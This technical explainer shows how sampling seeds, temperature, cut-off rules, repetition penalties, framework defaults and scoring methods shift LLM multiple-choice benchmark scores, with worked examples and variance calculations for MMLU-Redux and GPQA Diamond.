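# How random seeds and default decoding settings change LLM benchmark scores

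## How does a multiple-choice question become a benchmark score?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare models, and the score is usually the share of questions a model answered correctly. Multiple-choice benchmarks are popular partly because a short script can mark them.

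Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Running one requires an inference framework, such as Ollama, llama.cpp, vLLM, SGLang or Hugging Face transformers, which loads the weights and generates text. The weights determine how probable each possible next token is, and the framework picks one according to its decoding settings, which testers can change but often leave at their defaults. Two people can therefore test the same weights on the same questions and publish different scores.

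### From the question to the logits

A tester might give a model this prompt:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
A. Nitrogen
B. Oxygen
C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

The layout follows the A-to-D template in *Concepts & Architecture*, the documentation for the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks. For a chat model, the software also wraps the prompt in a chat template, a fixed frame of text and special tokens that matches the format in which the developers trained the model to hold conversations. For example, one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the model's reply. Leaving out the template or using the wrong one changes the model's input and so every number computed from it.

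The model then computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. Suppose that right after "Answer:" the tokens A, B, C and D have logits of 3.0, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.5, and that all other tokens have logits so low that they hardly matter. (These values are only an illustration.) The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

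$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. For A, $e^{3.0}$ is about 20.1, and the four exponentials add up to about 34.1, so A gets a probability of 0.59. B gets 0.26, C 0.10 and D 0.05.

### How the framework picks a token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here A, without any randomness. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. In practice, the framework generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.59 gives A, from 0.59 to 0.85 gives B, from 0.85 to 0.95 gives C, and anything higher gives D. A draw of 0.30 therefore gives A, the right answer, while a draw of 0.70 gives B, which is wrong. Over many draws, sampling picks a wrong answer 41% of the time, even though A is more than twice as probable as B.

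The random numbers come from an algorithm that turns one starting number, the sampling seed, into a long, random-looking sequence. Reusing a seed gives the same draws, at least in principle, while changing it gives new ones. The seed does not change the probabilities themselves.

Temperature, written $T$, does change the probabilities. The framework divides every logit by $T$ before it applies softmax:

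$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.8, the four logits become 3.75, 2.75, 1.5 and 0.625, and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24, 0.07 and 0.03. Sampling now picks an answer other than A 34% of the time. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of A approaches 1. Dividing by zero is undefined, so frameworks treat a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

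Most frameworks also offer rules that discard unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. These rules come from work on open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that the language model GPT-2 got stuck in loops when the decoding method searched for the most probable text, and wrote incoherently when it sampled from the full distribution. They blamed the incoherence on a tail of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, which together take up a good deal of probability. Three rules for cutting off this tail are now common:

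- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 only A and B survive, at 0.69 and 0.31.
- Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, A and B are not enough (0.85), so C joins them (0.95) and only D drops out. The rescaled probabilities are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10, and A loses 38% of the draws.
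- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1 the threshold is 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.059, which removes D. With 0.05 it is 0.029, and all four letters stay.

Holtzman and colleagues argued that a fixed k fits some situations badly, because hundreds of next words may be reasonable after one text and only one after another. Top-p adapts to this, but it lets in more unlikely tokens as the temperature rises. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p for that reason in *Turning Up the Heat*. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows, the next word should be "light". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, top-p still keeps words such as "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

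The order of these operations matters too. Debian's manual page for *llama-server*, the server program of llama.cpp, lists temperature last in the default sequence, after top-k, top-p and min-p. According to Nguyen and colleagues, transformers and vLLM apply min-p after temperature. In the nitrogen question, a top-p of 0.9 removes only D if the framework applies it before temperature. If the framework applies a temperature of 0.8 first, A and B together reach 0.902, just over the limit, so top-p removes C as well.

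| Settings | A | B | C | D | A loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 41% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 | 38% |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0 | 32% |
| Temperature 0.8, then top-p 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 27% |

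The last two rows have the same values for both settings, so readers of a report that gives only "temperature 0.8, top-p 0.9" can't tell which of the two distributions the model's answers came from.

The repetition penalty, by contrast, can change an answer without any random draw. It comes from *CTRL* (2019), a paper on a language model of the same name, and divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a factor θ. A θ of 1 has no effect, and the paper recommends about 1.2 with greedy decoding. The original formula covers only generated tokens, but in transformers the penalty also covers the prompt by default, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documentation. A multiple-choice prompt contains all four letters. If the tokenizer encodes them the same way in the option list and in the answer, a penalty of 1.2 divides all four logits by 1.2. Among the letters,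 this is equivalent to a temperature of 1.2, and the probability of A falls from 0.59 to 0.54. Words that did not appear in the prompt keep their full logits and become relatively more likely.

The penalty causes problems when it applies to some letters and not others. This can happen when the framework applies it only to a limited window of recent tokens and the model has just discussed option A at length. A's logit then drops from 3.0 to 2.5, still above B's 2.2. With a penalty of 1.4, it drops to 2.14, and even greedy decoding selects B.

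### From the token to the score

After the model responds, a script has to find the answer letter in the text. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, a study of how test software affects scores, converts the output to capitals, searches for a free-standing A, B, C or D, and counts the output as wrong if there is none. This search can mistake the English article "a" for option A, because the two look the same in capitals. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a separate language model to extract the answer, tells it not to solve the question, and records when a response contains no clear answer or several conflicting ones.

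The script compares each extracted letter with the answer key, and the score is the number of matches divided by the number of questions. If the model answers with a single letter, a question earns 1 point under greedy decoding when the correct option is the most probable one and 0 otherwise, while under sampling it earns, on average, the probability of the correct option. The nitrogen question earns 1 point under greedy decoding and an average of 0.59 under sampling at temperature 1. If the correct answer were B, it would earn 0 under greedy decoding and an average of 0.26 under sampling.

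Sampling therefore loses points where the model prefers the right answer and gains some where it prefers a wrong one. The losses should normally be larger. Suppose many questions have these same four probabilities and the model is well calibrated, so that options with a probability of 0.59 are correct 59% of the time. Greedy decoding would score 59% on these questions, while sampling would score 0.59² + 0.26² + 0.10² + 0.05², or about 43%. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so actual results can differ from this in either direction.

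### Likelihood scoring and generation scoring

So far the model has written its answer, and a script has read it. This is generation scoring. Likelihood scoring skips the writing: the test software asks the model how probable each option is and takes the highest. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared task on Arabic and Islamic culture, compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Other tests compare the full text of the options. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, computes for each option $y$ and prompt $x$

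$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the option. Every token adds a negative number to this sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. An option of four tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each has a total of −2.0 and loses to a single token at −1.5. For this reason the reported results divide by the length, and the four-token option then wins with −0.5 against −1.5.

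Likelihood scoring does not sample tokens, so a sampling seed has no effect on it. Temperature does not affect the choice between single letters either, because dividing all logits by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* had to use generated text for closed models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining, and matching generated answers is standard after further training.

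In the nitrogen example, comparing the letters' likelihoods gives the same answer as greedily generating one token, but the two methods can give very different results. Parupudi ran 12 open-weight models on 3,679 four-option questions, always with greedy decoding, under 26 combinations of option order, prompt wording and scoring method. In the reference set-up, which used generation, the models answered about 75% of the questions correctly on average. Only 31% stayed correct when the scoring method varied, compared with 60% when the option order varied. The model gemma4-31b ranked first in the reference set-up but ninth and tenth under the two likelihood versions, while mixtral-8x7b rose from eleventh to a near-tie for first.

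The likelihood versions also left the list of options out of the prompt and scored each option's text as a continuation of the question. The experiment therefore changed both the prompt and the scoring method, and Parupudi does not claim that all likelihood methods would behave this way.

In generation scoring, seeds and temperature can affect the chosen letter much more when the model writes a long answer than when it writes only the letter. Parupudi allowed eight new tokens, enough for a direct answer. Other tests ask the model to reason first, so the letter may come after hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model picks each of those tokens under the same decoding settings, and the logits for A to D at the end depend on everything it wrote before. If the most probable token had a 99% chance at every step, a 300-token answer would follow the greedy path from start to finish only about 5%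 of the time. Most departures from that path are harmless changes of wording, but a single wrong step in a calculation can lead to a different letter.

### MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond

Most of the evidence on seeds and decoding settings in multiple-choice tests comes from two benchmarks. The older one, MMLU-Redux, is a hand-checked sample of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check the sample for *Are We Done with MMLU?* and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer key, two correct options or a missing part of the question. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had a problem. The current version of MMLU-Redux has 5,700 questions, 100 per subject, but the experiments on decoding mostly used an earlier one with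 3,000 questions in 30 subjects. For example, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the earlier version in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* and had the models write out their reasoning instead of comparing the probabilities of the answer letters.

MMLU-Redux labels the faulty questions but does not correct their answer keys, so testers have to decide whether to count them. On virology, for example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% and ranked 16th with all questions included, but scored 93% and ranked first when Gema and colleagues kept only the sound ones.

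GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of much harder questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by domain experts so that a web search does not reveal the answer. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists three nested versions with 546, 448 and 198 questions. The smallest is GPQA Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question qualified for Diamond only if both expert reviewers answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts failed. On the 448-question set, where guessing gives 25%, experts reached 65% and non-experts reached 34%, even though the non-experts had more than half an hour of web access per question.

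Both benchmarks can also use a data seed, which determines the questions, worked examples or option orders in a test. It can change a score even with greedy decoding or likelihood scoring. Parupudi used one seed to select the questions, a second to shuffle the options, and a sampling seed, which had no effect at temperature 0. If a report mentions only "the seed", it could be any of these.

The two benchmarks differ most in size. One answer changes the score by 0.03 percentage points on the 3,000-question MMLU-Redux and by half a point on GPQA Diamond. If a model gets four more GPQA Diamond questions right by chance, its score rises by two points.

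## Which decoding settings does a local framework use when the tester sets none?

A test script can send a framework just a model's name and a question. The framework still needs a temperature, cut-offs, a penalty and a seed before it can pick a token, so it supplies the missing values itself. It searches up to four places and takes the first value it finds:

1. The request. Any value that the script sends with the question comes first.
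2. The server's start-up options, if the person who started it chose any.
3. The model's own file. Developers often publish recommended settings with the weights. On Hugging Face these are in a file called generation_config.json. GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads, can hold them as metadata, and Ollama keeps them in a Modelfile, a short recipe for packaging a model.
4. The framework's fallback values, which are part of its source code.

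The framework looks up each setting separately, so the final settings can come from different sources. Suppose a model's file sets a temperature of 0.7 and a repetition penalty of 1.05, and the tester sends only a temperature of 0. The framework then decodes greedily but still applies the penalty, which can change the answer.

A setting can also get lost because frameworks name it differently. The repetition penalty is `repetition_penalty` in vLLM and transformers but `repeat_penalty` in Ollama and llama.cpp. If a request to Ollama 0.9.0 contains an unrecognised option name, the server logs a warning and continues with the default, according to *package api*, the part of Ollama's source code that defines requests. An unrecognised name in a Modelfile causes an error.

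### The fallback values

The table shows what each framework uses if the first three places are empty. The Ollama row comes from Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* as of November 2026, and the llama.cpp row from Debian's manual page for llama-server, dated August 2026. For vLLM, the seed and context length come from Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, the manual for a commercial package of vLLM. All other values come from the 2025 releases of vLLM, SGLang and transformers, and newer releases may differ.

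| Framework | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p | Repetition penalty | Seed | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama (Nov 2026) | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0, but see below | 2,048, but see below |
| llama.cpp (Aug 2026) | 0.8 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | random | from the model |
| vLLM (2025) | 1.0 | off | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | from the model |
| SGLang (2025) | 1.0 | off | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | random | from the model |
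| transformers (2025) | greedy | 50, if sampling | 1.0 | off | 1.0 | random, if sampling | from the model |

A top-p of 1.0, a min-p of 0.0 and a repetition penalty of 1.0 have no effect. With its default settings, transformers always answers A on the nitrogen question. llama.cpp picks A 68% of the time, as does Ollama when it runs the model through llama.cpp, because top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95 both remove only D. vLLM and SGLang draw from the full distribution and pick A 59% of the time.

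Ollama and llama.cpp agree here, but their cut-offs can give different results when the top token is more probable. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.92 and the second 0.05. Ollama's top-p of 0.9 keeps only the top token. llama.cpp's top-p of 0.95 keeps both, and its min-p threshold of 0.046 doesn't remove the second. At a temperature of 0.8, llama.cpp then samples the second token 2.6% of the time. That hardly matters for a one-letter answer. In a long chain of reasoning with twenty such positions, however, Ollama would never sample the less likely token, while llama.cpp would do so at least once in about 40% of answers.

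The context length is the maximum number of tokens that the prompt and answer can take up together. It does not affect how the framework picks a token, but a short one can cut off a model's reasoning before it gives an answer letter, or drop part of a long prompt. Ollama's documentation still gives 2,048 tokens, but since version 0.15.5, from early 2026, Ollama has set the value according to the graphics card's memory. The release notes in repo1.dso.mil's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0* give 4,096 tokens for cards with less than 24 GiB, 32,768 for cards with 24 to 48 GiB and 262,144 above that. Two testers running the same model on the same Ollama version can therefore get different limits if their cards differ in memory.

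llama.cpp normally reads the context length from the model, but it also has an option, on by default, that adjusts unset values to fit the available memory. This can shrink the context to as little as 4,096 tokens. With transformers, the more common problem is the length of the answer: unless the tester or the model's file sets a limit, it stops after 20 new tokens. That is enough for a letter but far too short for a reasoned answer.

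### One request, two frameworks

Suppose a tester starts vLLM's server with only the model's name, and a script sends it the nitrogen question with no decoding settings. The server's `--generation-config` option defaults to "auto", so vLLM takes the missing settings from generation_config.json in the model's folder. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models, Meta's file sets a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. vLLM applies the temperature first, which gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.20. Together these exceed 0.9, so top-p removes C and D, and A is drawn 79% of the time.

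If the tester had started the server with `--generation-config vllm`, vLLM would have ignored Meta's file and used its own fallback values, and A would have won 59% of the draws. The `--override-generation-config` option changes individual values. According to Red Hat, vLLM merges these values into the model's file if the first option is "auto" and uses only these values if it is "vllm". Overriding the temperature to 0.5 therefore keeps Meta's top-p with "auto" but drops it with "vllm". The model's file can also set a limit on new tokens, which vLLM enforces for every request.

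In llama.cpp, when a request sets no sampling options, llama-server uses any that the tester gave at start-up. If there are none, it looks for sampling values in the GGUF file, a feature that pull request 17120 added in late 2025. The conversion script can now copy the developer's values from generation_config.json into that file. Older GGUF files lack these values, so the server falls back to temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. Two GGUF files made from the same weights can therefore produce different answers if one was converted before the change. Testers can check a running server's settings with a GET request to `/props`, according to the guide *Sampling args in llama-server*.

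The client can also affect the settings. llama.cpp includes a web chat page that used to have its own default sampling values, so a question typed there could run under different settings from the same question sent by a script. The developers ended this in March 2026 with a change titled *Server becomes the source of truth for sampling parameter defaults*.

The default temperature for Llama 3.2 depends on the file the framework reads. The command `ollama show --modelfile` prints a model's Modelfile, and the example output for Llama 3.2 in Ollama's documentation contains a chat template and some stop markers but no temperature or top-p. Ollama runs a package like this at its fallback temperature of 0.8, while vLLM uses the 0.6 from Meta's file. On the nitrogen question, a tester who sets nothing therefore gets A in 68% of draws with Ollama and 79% with vLLM.

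### Defaults change between versions

Ollama's default repetition penalty depends on the version. Older documentation and the source code of version 0.9.0, from mid-2025, list 1.1. The November 2026 documentation lists 1.0, which switches the penalty off. The default changed in version 0.32.10. lazycat.cloud (2026), a site that distributes Ollama as a package, listed that version's first release candidate on 13 August 2026, with a note that models without their own `repeat_penalty` now default to 1.0, "matching other engines".

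Even a repeat penalty of 1.1 can change the answer to a close question. If A has a logit of 2.4 and B has 2.2, and only A appears in the last 64 tokens (Ollama's default window), the penalty lowers A's logit to 2.18 and B ranks first. Before August 2026, this could happen to a tester who set temperature 0 and never set a penalty.

The documented penalty of 1.1 may not have reached every model. Ollama has used several engines, and penalties only work if the engine keeps a record of past tokens. *Commit graph*, a copy of Ollama's change log, shows that Jeffrey Morgan added "token history sampling parameters" to Ollama's own engine on 1 March 2026 and reverted the change on 10 March. Models on that engine probably ran without any penalty for most of the time it was in use. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) announced that version 0.30, released in June 2026, supports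 GGUF models through llama.cpp. Because llama.cpp does apply penalties, the 1.1 may have taken effect for some models only between June and August. A report that says "Ollama, default settings" without a version doesn't show whether the penalty was applied.

Ollama also changed the defaults for its OpenAI-compatible interface, which lets software written for OpenAI's models use local ones. Until version 0.40.14, released on 3 November 2026, this interface replaced the model's own temperature and top-p with 1.0 if the client sent none. According to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), such clients now get the model's own values, as users of Ollama's native interface already did. Before this change, a benchmark program could therefore test a model at temperature 1.0 while a chat user on the same server got the temperature in the Modelfile.

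Two installations of the same Ollama version may use different settings for the same model name. Qwen 3.5 models kept repeating themselves in Ollama because of a missing presence penalty, a fixed deduction from the logit of every token that has already appeared. The release notes for version 0.17.5 announced a fix and added that users might have to download the models again. Someone who updated Ollama but kept the old download could therefore still have the old settings.

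llama.cpp has changed as well. In an early version of its server, a bug in the OpenAI-style interface set two cut-offs to zero. This left only one candidate token, so the server could not sample at any temperature. After the repair, in llama.cpp's *Fix OpenAI server sampling w.r.t. temp and seed*, the interface still gave the same answer every time unless the client asked for a temperature above 0. The current manual lists a temperature of 0.8 and a random seed, so scripts that once got repeatable answers by leaving the temperature out may now get varying ones.

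The meaning of a value can also change between versions. In llama.cpp, setting the repetition penalty's window to −1 used to apply the penalty to the whole context. According to the changelog of localLLM, an R package for using llama.cpp, newer versions of llama.cpp no longer support this, and −1 would silently turn the penalty off. The package now reports an error for negative values. Ollama's documentation still lists −1 as the setting for the whole context.

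### What happens when nobody sets a seed

In version 0.9.0, Ollama uses a random seed when the tester sets none, although its documentation gives the default as 0. The function that fills in the defaults sets the seed to −1, which means a new random seed in llama.cpp. This explains why users who set no seed report varying answers to the same prompt. A fixed seed would give the same text each time, at least on the same machine. The documentation was probably still misleading in November 2026, since llama.cpp now runs Ollama's GGUF models and also treats −1 as random. A tester who wants repeatable draws has to send a seed explicitly, even if it is 0.

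vLLM went the other way, from no fixed seed to a fixed one. In version 0.8.3, the example script vLLM's *Reproduciblity* warned that the default seed was None and that the results were not reproducible. By version 0.10.1, vLLM's *Reproducibility* limited that warning to V0, the older of vLLM's two engines. Red Hat lists a default of 0 and gives the reason: when several graphics cards share a model, they need a common seed, because otherwise each might sample a different token.

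vLLM can answer a repeated question differently even with its default seed of 0. The seed sets where a sequence of random numbers begins when the server starts, and all requests without their own seed draw from that sequence, so the second copy of a question gets later numbers than the first. The developers also warned in the 0.8.3 script that the online server does not support reproducibility, because they could hardly control the order in which it processes requests.

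After generating text, the newer script also draws a number from Python's own random number generator. The number is the same on every run because vLLM has set that generator's seed too. The script runs vLLM in the same process as the user's code. If a tester's program loads vLLM this way and then shuffles the answer options with Python's generator, every run may use the same shuffle. The sampling seed then also fixes the order of the answer options, and repeated runs will show less variation than the tester intended to measure.

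### The order of the samplers

llama.cpp calls each step that changes or removes candidate tokens a sampler. Debian's manual page gives the default sequence as penalties, DRY, top-n-sigma, top-k, typical-p, top-p, min-p, XTC and temperature. DRY penalises repeated phrases, and top-n-sigma, typical-p and XTC are further rules for removing tokens. All four are off by default, and so are the penalties. An unset request therefore goes through top-k, top-p, min-p and temperature, in that order, before the random draw. The `--samplers` option lets a tester change the sequence.

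llama.cpp applies temperature last, so temperature cannot change which tokens remain. In the nitrogen question, a top-p of 0.95 keeps A, B and C at any temperature, and a temperature of 1.5 then gives A 53% of the draws. vLLM applies temperature first, so the distribution is already flatter when top-p acts. With the same settings, A, B and C have a combined probability of only 0.91, so top-p also keeps D, and A gets 48% of the draws. A high temperature is therefore riskier in vLLM than in llama.cpp, because more unlikely tokens remain. At low temperatures, vLLM removes more tokens than llama.cpp does.

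The position of the penalty also matters. mistral.rs, another framework for running models locally, applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p, and the penalties last, according to its documentation page *Sampling parameters*. If the temperature is 0.8, top-p is 0.9, the repetition penalty is 1.1 and only A has appeared recently, the probabilities of A and B add up to 0.902 at the top-p cut-off. This removes C and D, and A loses 34% of the draws. If mistral.rs applied the penalty first, A and B would add up to only 0.88, so C would survive and A would lose 40% of the draws, as it does in llama.cpp's order.

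Dividing a logit by the penalty and by the temperature gives the same result in either order, so the order matters only when a top-k, top-p or min-p cut-off comes between the two steps. Under greedy decoding, the cut-offs have no effect because they never remove the most probable token, so of these settings only the penalty can change the output.

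## How far can a random seed move a multiple-choice score?

On a multiple-choice benchmark with thousands of questions, a new sampling seed usually changes a model's score by less than one percentage point. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a change of two or three points is normal, and single runs of the same model have differed by as much as 16.6 points. Data seeds can have larger or smaller effects, depending on what they change in the test.

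### Data seeds and the order of the options

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, used data seed 42 to pick 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Another seed would have picked different questions, perhaps slightly easier ones.

They also measured how much the order of the options matters without random sampling. They ran four models at temperature 0, rotated each question's options through all positions, and counted the questions on which the model's choice changed at least once. On MMLU, the choice changed on 20% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 23% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% with Qwen2.5-7B and 55% with Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the shares ranged from 6% to 30%. A few of these changes may come from the hosted services, which don't always repeat an answer at temperature 0.

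When Hanna and Feng asked Llama to reason before answering MMLU questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions of the right answer fell from 5.6 points to 0.8. But 53% of its answers still depended on the order of the options, so a model can look unbiased on average even when many of its individual answers change with the order.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, tested how option order affects the GPQA Diamond scores of 20 open-weight reasoning models, including four with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1. Each model answered the whole test 64 times under vLLM, and the researchers averaged the results. In their baseline layout, the right answer was always option A. When they moved it to B, C or D, scores changed by 1.1 to 12.4 points, and 12 of the 20 models moved by more than 5. In a separate test,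 they kept the right answer first but relabeled the options so that the letters started at B, C or D, which changed scores by 5.0 to 16.0 points. Repeating the baseline unchanged moved no model's average by more than 0.7 points, so chance can't explain the shifts.

The models generally scored best in the baseline layout. This matters because, according to Zhu and colleagues, some open-source test programs put the right answer at A by default. DeepSeek's published scores for the four distilled models are 2.2 to 6.5 points below the baseline averages. If DeepSeek shuffled the answer options, that would explain such a gap, but Zhu and colleagues did not establish the cause.

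Changing the seed that shuffles each question's options separately affects the score much less than moving every right answer at once. Any shuffle puts roughly a quarter of the right answers under each letter. On 198 questions, the number under A typically varies by about six from one shuffle to the next. If accuracy were 8 percentage points higher when the right answer is at A, those six questions would move the score by about 0.25 points. Whether the options are shuffled can therefore matter far more than which seed is used.

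### The spread to expect from independent draws

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly under its decoding settings. In one run, the question contributes 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a variable is $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the random draws for different questions are independent, the variances add up. The score is the sum divided by the number of questions $N$, which divides the variance by $N^2$:

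$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it measures how far a single run typically is from the model's long-run average. About 95% of runs fall within two standard deviations of that average.

A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the variance. One that it gets right half the time adds the maximum, 0.25, and the nitrogen question at temperature 1 adds 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.24. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.12 over a 198-question test, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.12/198), or about 2.5 points. If it averages 0.10 over 3,000 questions, the standard deviation is about 0.6 points. For the same average, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many questions.

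Zhu and colleagues list 64 separate runs of each DeepSeek model in their appendix, which can be used to check the formula. The standard deviations of the GPQA Diamond scores are 3.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.2 for the 7-billion, 2.2 for the 14-billion and 2.3 for the 32-billion. Under the formula, these correspond to an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.19, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. All four are possible, since the average can't exceed 0.25, and they suggest that the two smaller models were inconsistent on more questions. The formula applies even though the models wrote long chains of reasoning before each answer, because it depends only on the probability that the final letter is right.

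It also covers a data seed that shuffles the options. In that case, $p_i$ is the share of option orders in which the model answers question $i$ correctly. In Hanna and Feng's test, 55% of Llama's MMLU answers changed with the order. If each of those questions added the maximum of 0.25 and the others added nothing, the average would be 0.14. The standard deviation between shuffles would then be at most 1.1 points on their 1,140 questions, and 2.6 points on a 198-question test with the same sensitivity. (This counts only the four rotations that they tried.)

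### When every question starts from the same random number

The formula assumes that each question gets its own random numbers. Sending the same seed with every question can break this assumption, even though it looks like good practice.

As in the nitrogen example, llama.cpp's *llama-sampler.cpp* and the engine in Ollama 0.9.0 draw one random number per token and use it to select from the candidates in listed order. llama.cpp's reset function returns the random number generator to the starting point set by the seed. Both servers very probably restart the generator with each request, because otherwise a fixed seed could not give the same text for a repeated prompt. If they do, and every question is sent with the same seed, the first token of every answer depends on the same random number.

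When a model answers with a single letter, the shared random number determines its answer to every question. On 100 questions like the nitrogen one, where the right answer is listed first and has a probability of 0.59, the model scores 100% if the shared number is 0.30 and 0% if it is 0.70. The average over many seeds is still 59%, but the standard deviation is 49 points, compared with 4.9 for independent draws.

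Real tests contain a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with two plausible options, and the framework sorts the options from most to least probable:

- On 60 easy questions, the right answer has a probability of 0.95.
- On 20 harder questions, the right answer leads with 0.60.
- On the other 20, a wrong answer leads with 0.70 and the right one has 0.30.

| Shared random number | 60 easy questions | 20 with the right answer at 0.60 | 20 with the right answer at 0.30 | Score |
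|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | right | wrong | right | 80% |
| Above 0.95 | wrong | wrong | right | 20% |

The average score is 75% whether or not the questions share a random number. The standard deviation is 3.4 points when each question gets its own number and 14 points when they share one. With a shared number, one seed in twenty gives a score of 20%.

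The variance formula needs an extra term for this case. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gets questions $i$ and $j$ both right in the same run, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \sum_{i \ne j}\left(p_{ij} - p_i p_j\right)\right]$$

The second sum is zero when the draws are independent, because $p_{ij}$ then equals $p_i p_j$. With a shared number, two copies of the nitrogen question are both right 59% of the time, compared with 35% for independent draws. The second sum contains about $N^2$ terms, so dividing by $N^2$ does not make it shrink as the test gets longer. If the test in the table had 3,000 questions in the same proportions, the standard deviation would fall to 0.6 points with independent draws but stay at 14 with a shared number. Repeating the run with the same seed would not reveal the problem, because the score would be the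 same each time.

llama.cpp sorts the candidates when top-k or top-p is on, as both are by default. If a tester switches off both, the candidates stay in the order of the model's vocabulary. A low random number then favours tokens that come early in the vocabulary, usually A over D, instead of the most probable ones.

vLLM draws differently. According to vLLM's *topk_topp_sampler*, the file that contains this step, a request with its own seed gets its own generator. The generator produces one random number for every token in the vocabulary, from an exponential distribution. vLLM then divides each token's probability by its random number and picks the token with the largest result. Over many draws, this selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires.

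If all questions have the same seed, they share the same random numbers. Suppose these are 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B, 1.5 for C and 0.7 for D. In the nitrogen question, A's result is 0.59/1.0, or 0.59, and B's is 0.26/0.2, or 1.3, so vLLM picks B. It also picks B in every other question where B is at least 30% as probable as the leading option. Sharing the numbers therefore favours the same letter across the test in vLLM, and the same rank in llama.cpp and Ollama, which sort the candidates. In vLLM, the effect on the score is smaller if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, because questions with the answer B gain while the others lose. If every right answer is A, no gains offset the losses.

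Requests without their own seed normally get different random numbers, but vLLM's code for one type of AMD graphics chip, gfx1250, can give them the same ones. If no request has a seed and top-k and top-p are off, the code draws one list of random numbers and uses it for every request in the same step. If a batch of questions with one-letter answers starts together, they could then share a draw even though the tester never set a seed.

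These consequences are derived from the source code, not measured. They should be strongest for one-letter answers. In long answers, the texts soon differ, so the same random number selects unrelated words, and the final letter depends on hundreds of draws. The spread should therefore be closer to the formula for independent draws. Testers can avoid the problem and keep their runs repeatable by giving each question a different seed, such as the run number times 10,000 plus the question number.

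### Stable scores from unstable answers

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM (2025) asked twelve open-weight models the same MMLU-Redux questions ten times. They used temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and ran the models mostly with Hugging Face transformers and its default top-k. They told the models to put the answer letter on the first line and cut the output off after three tokens, so the models answered directly, without reasoning.

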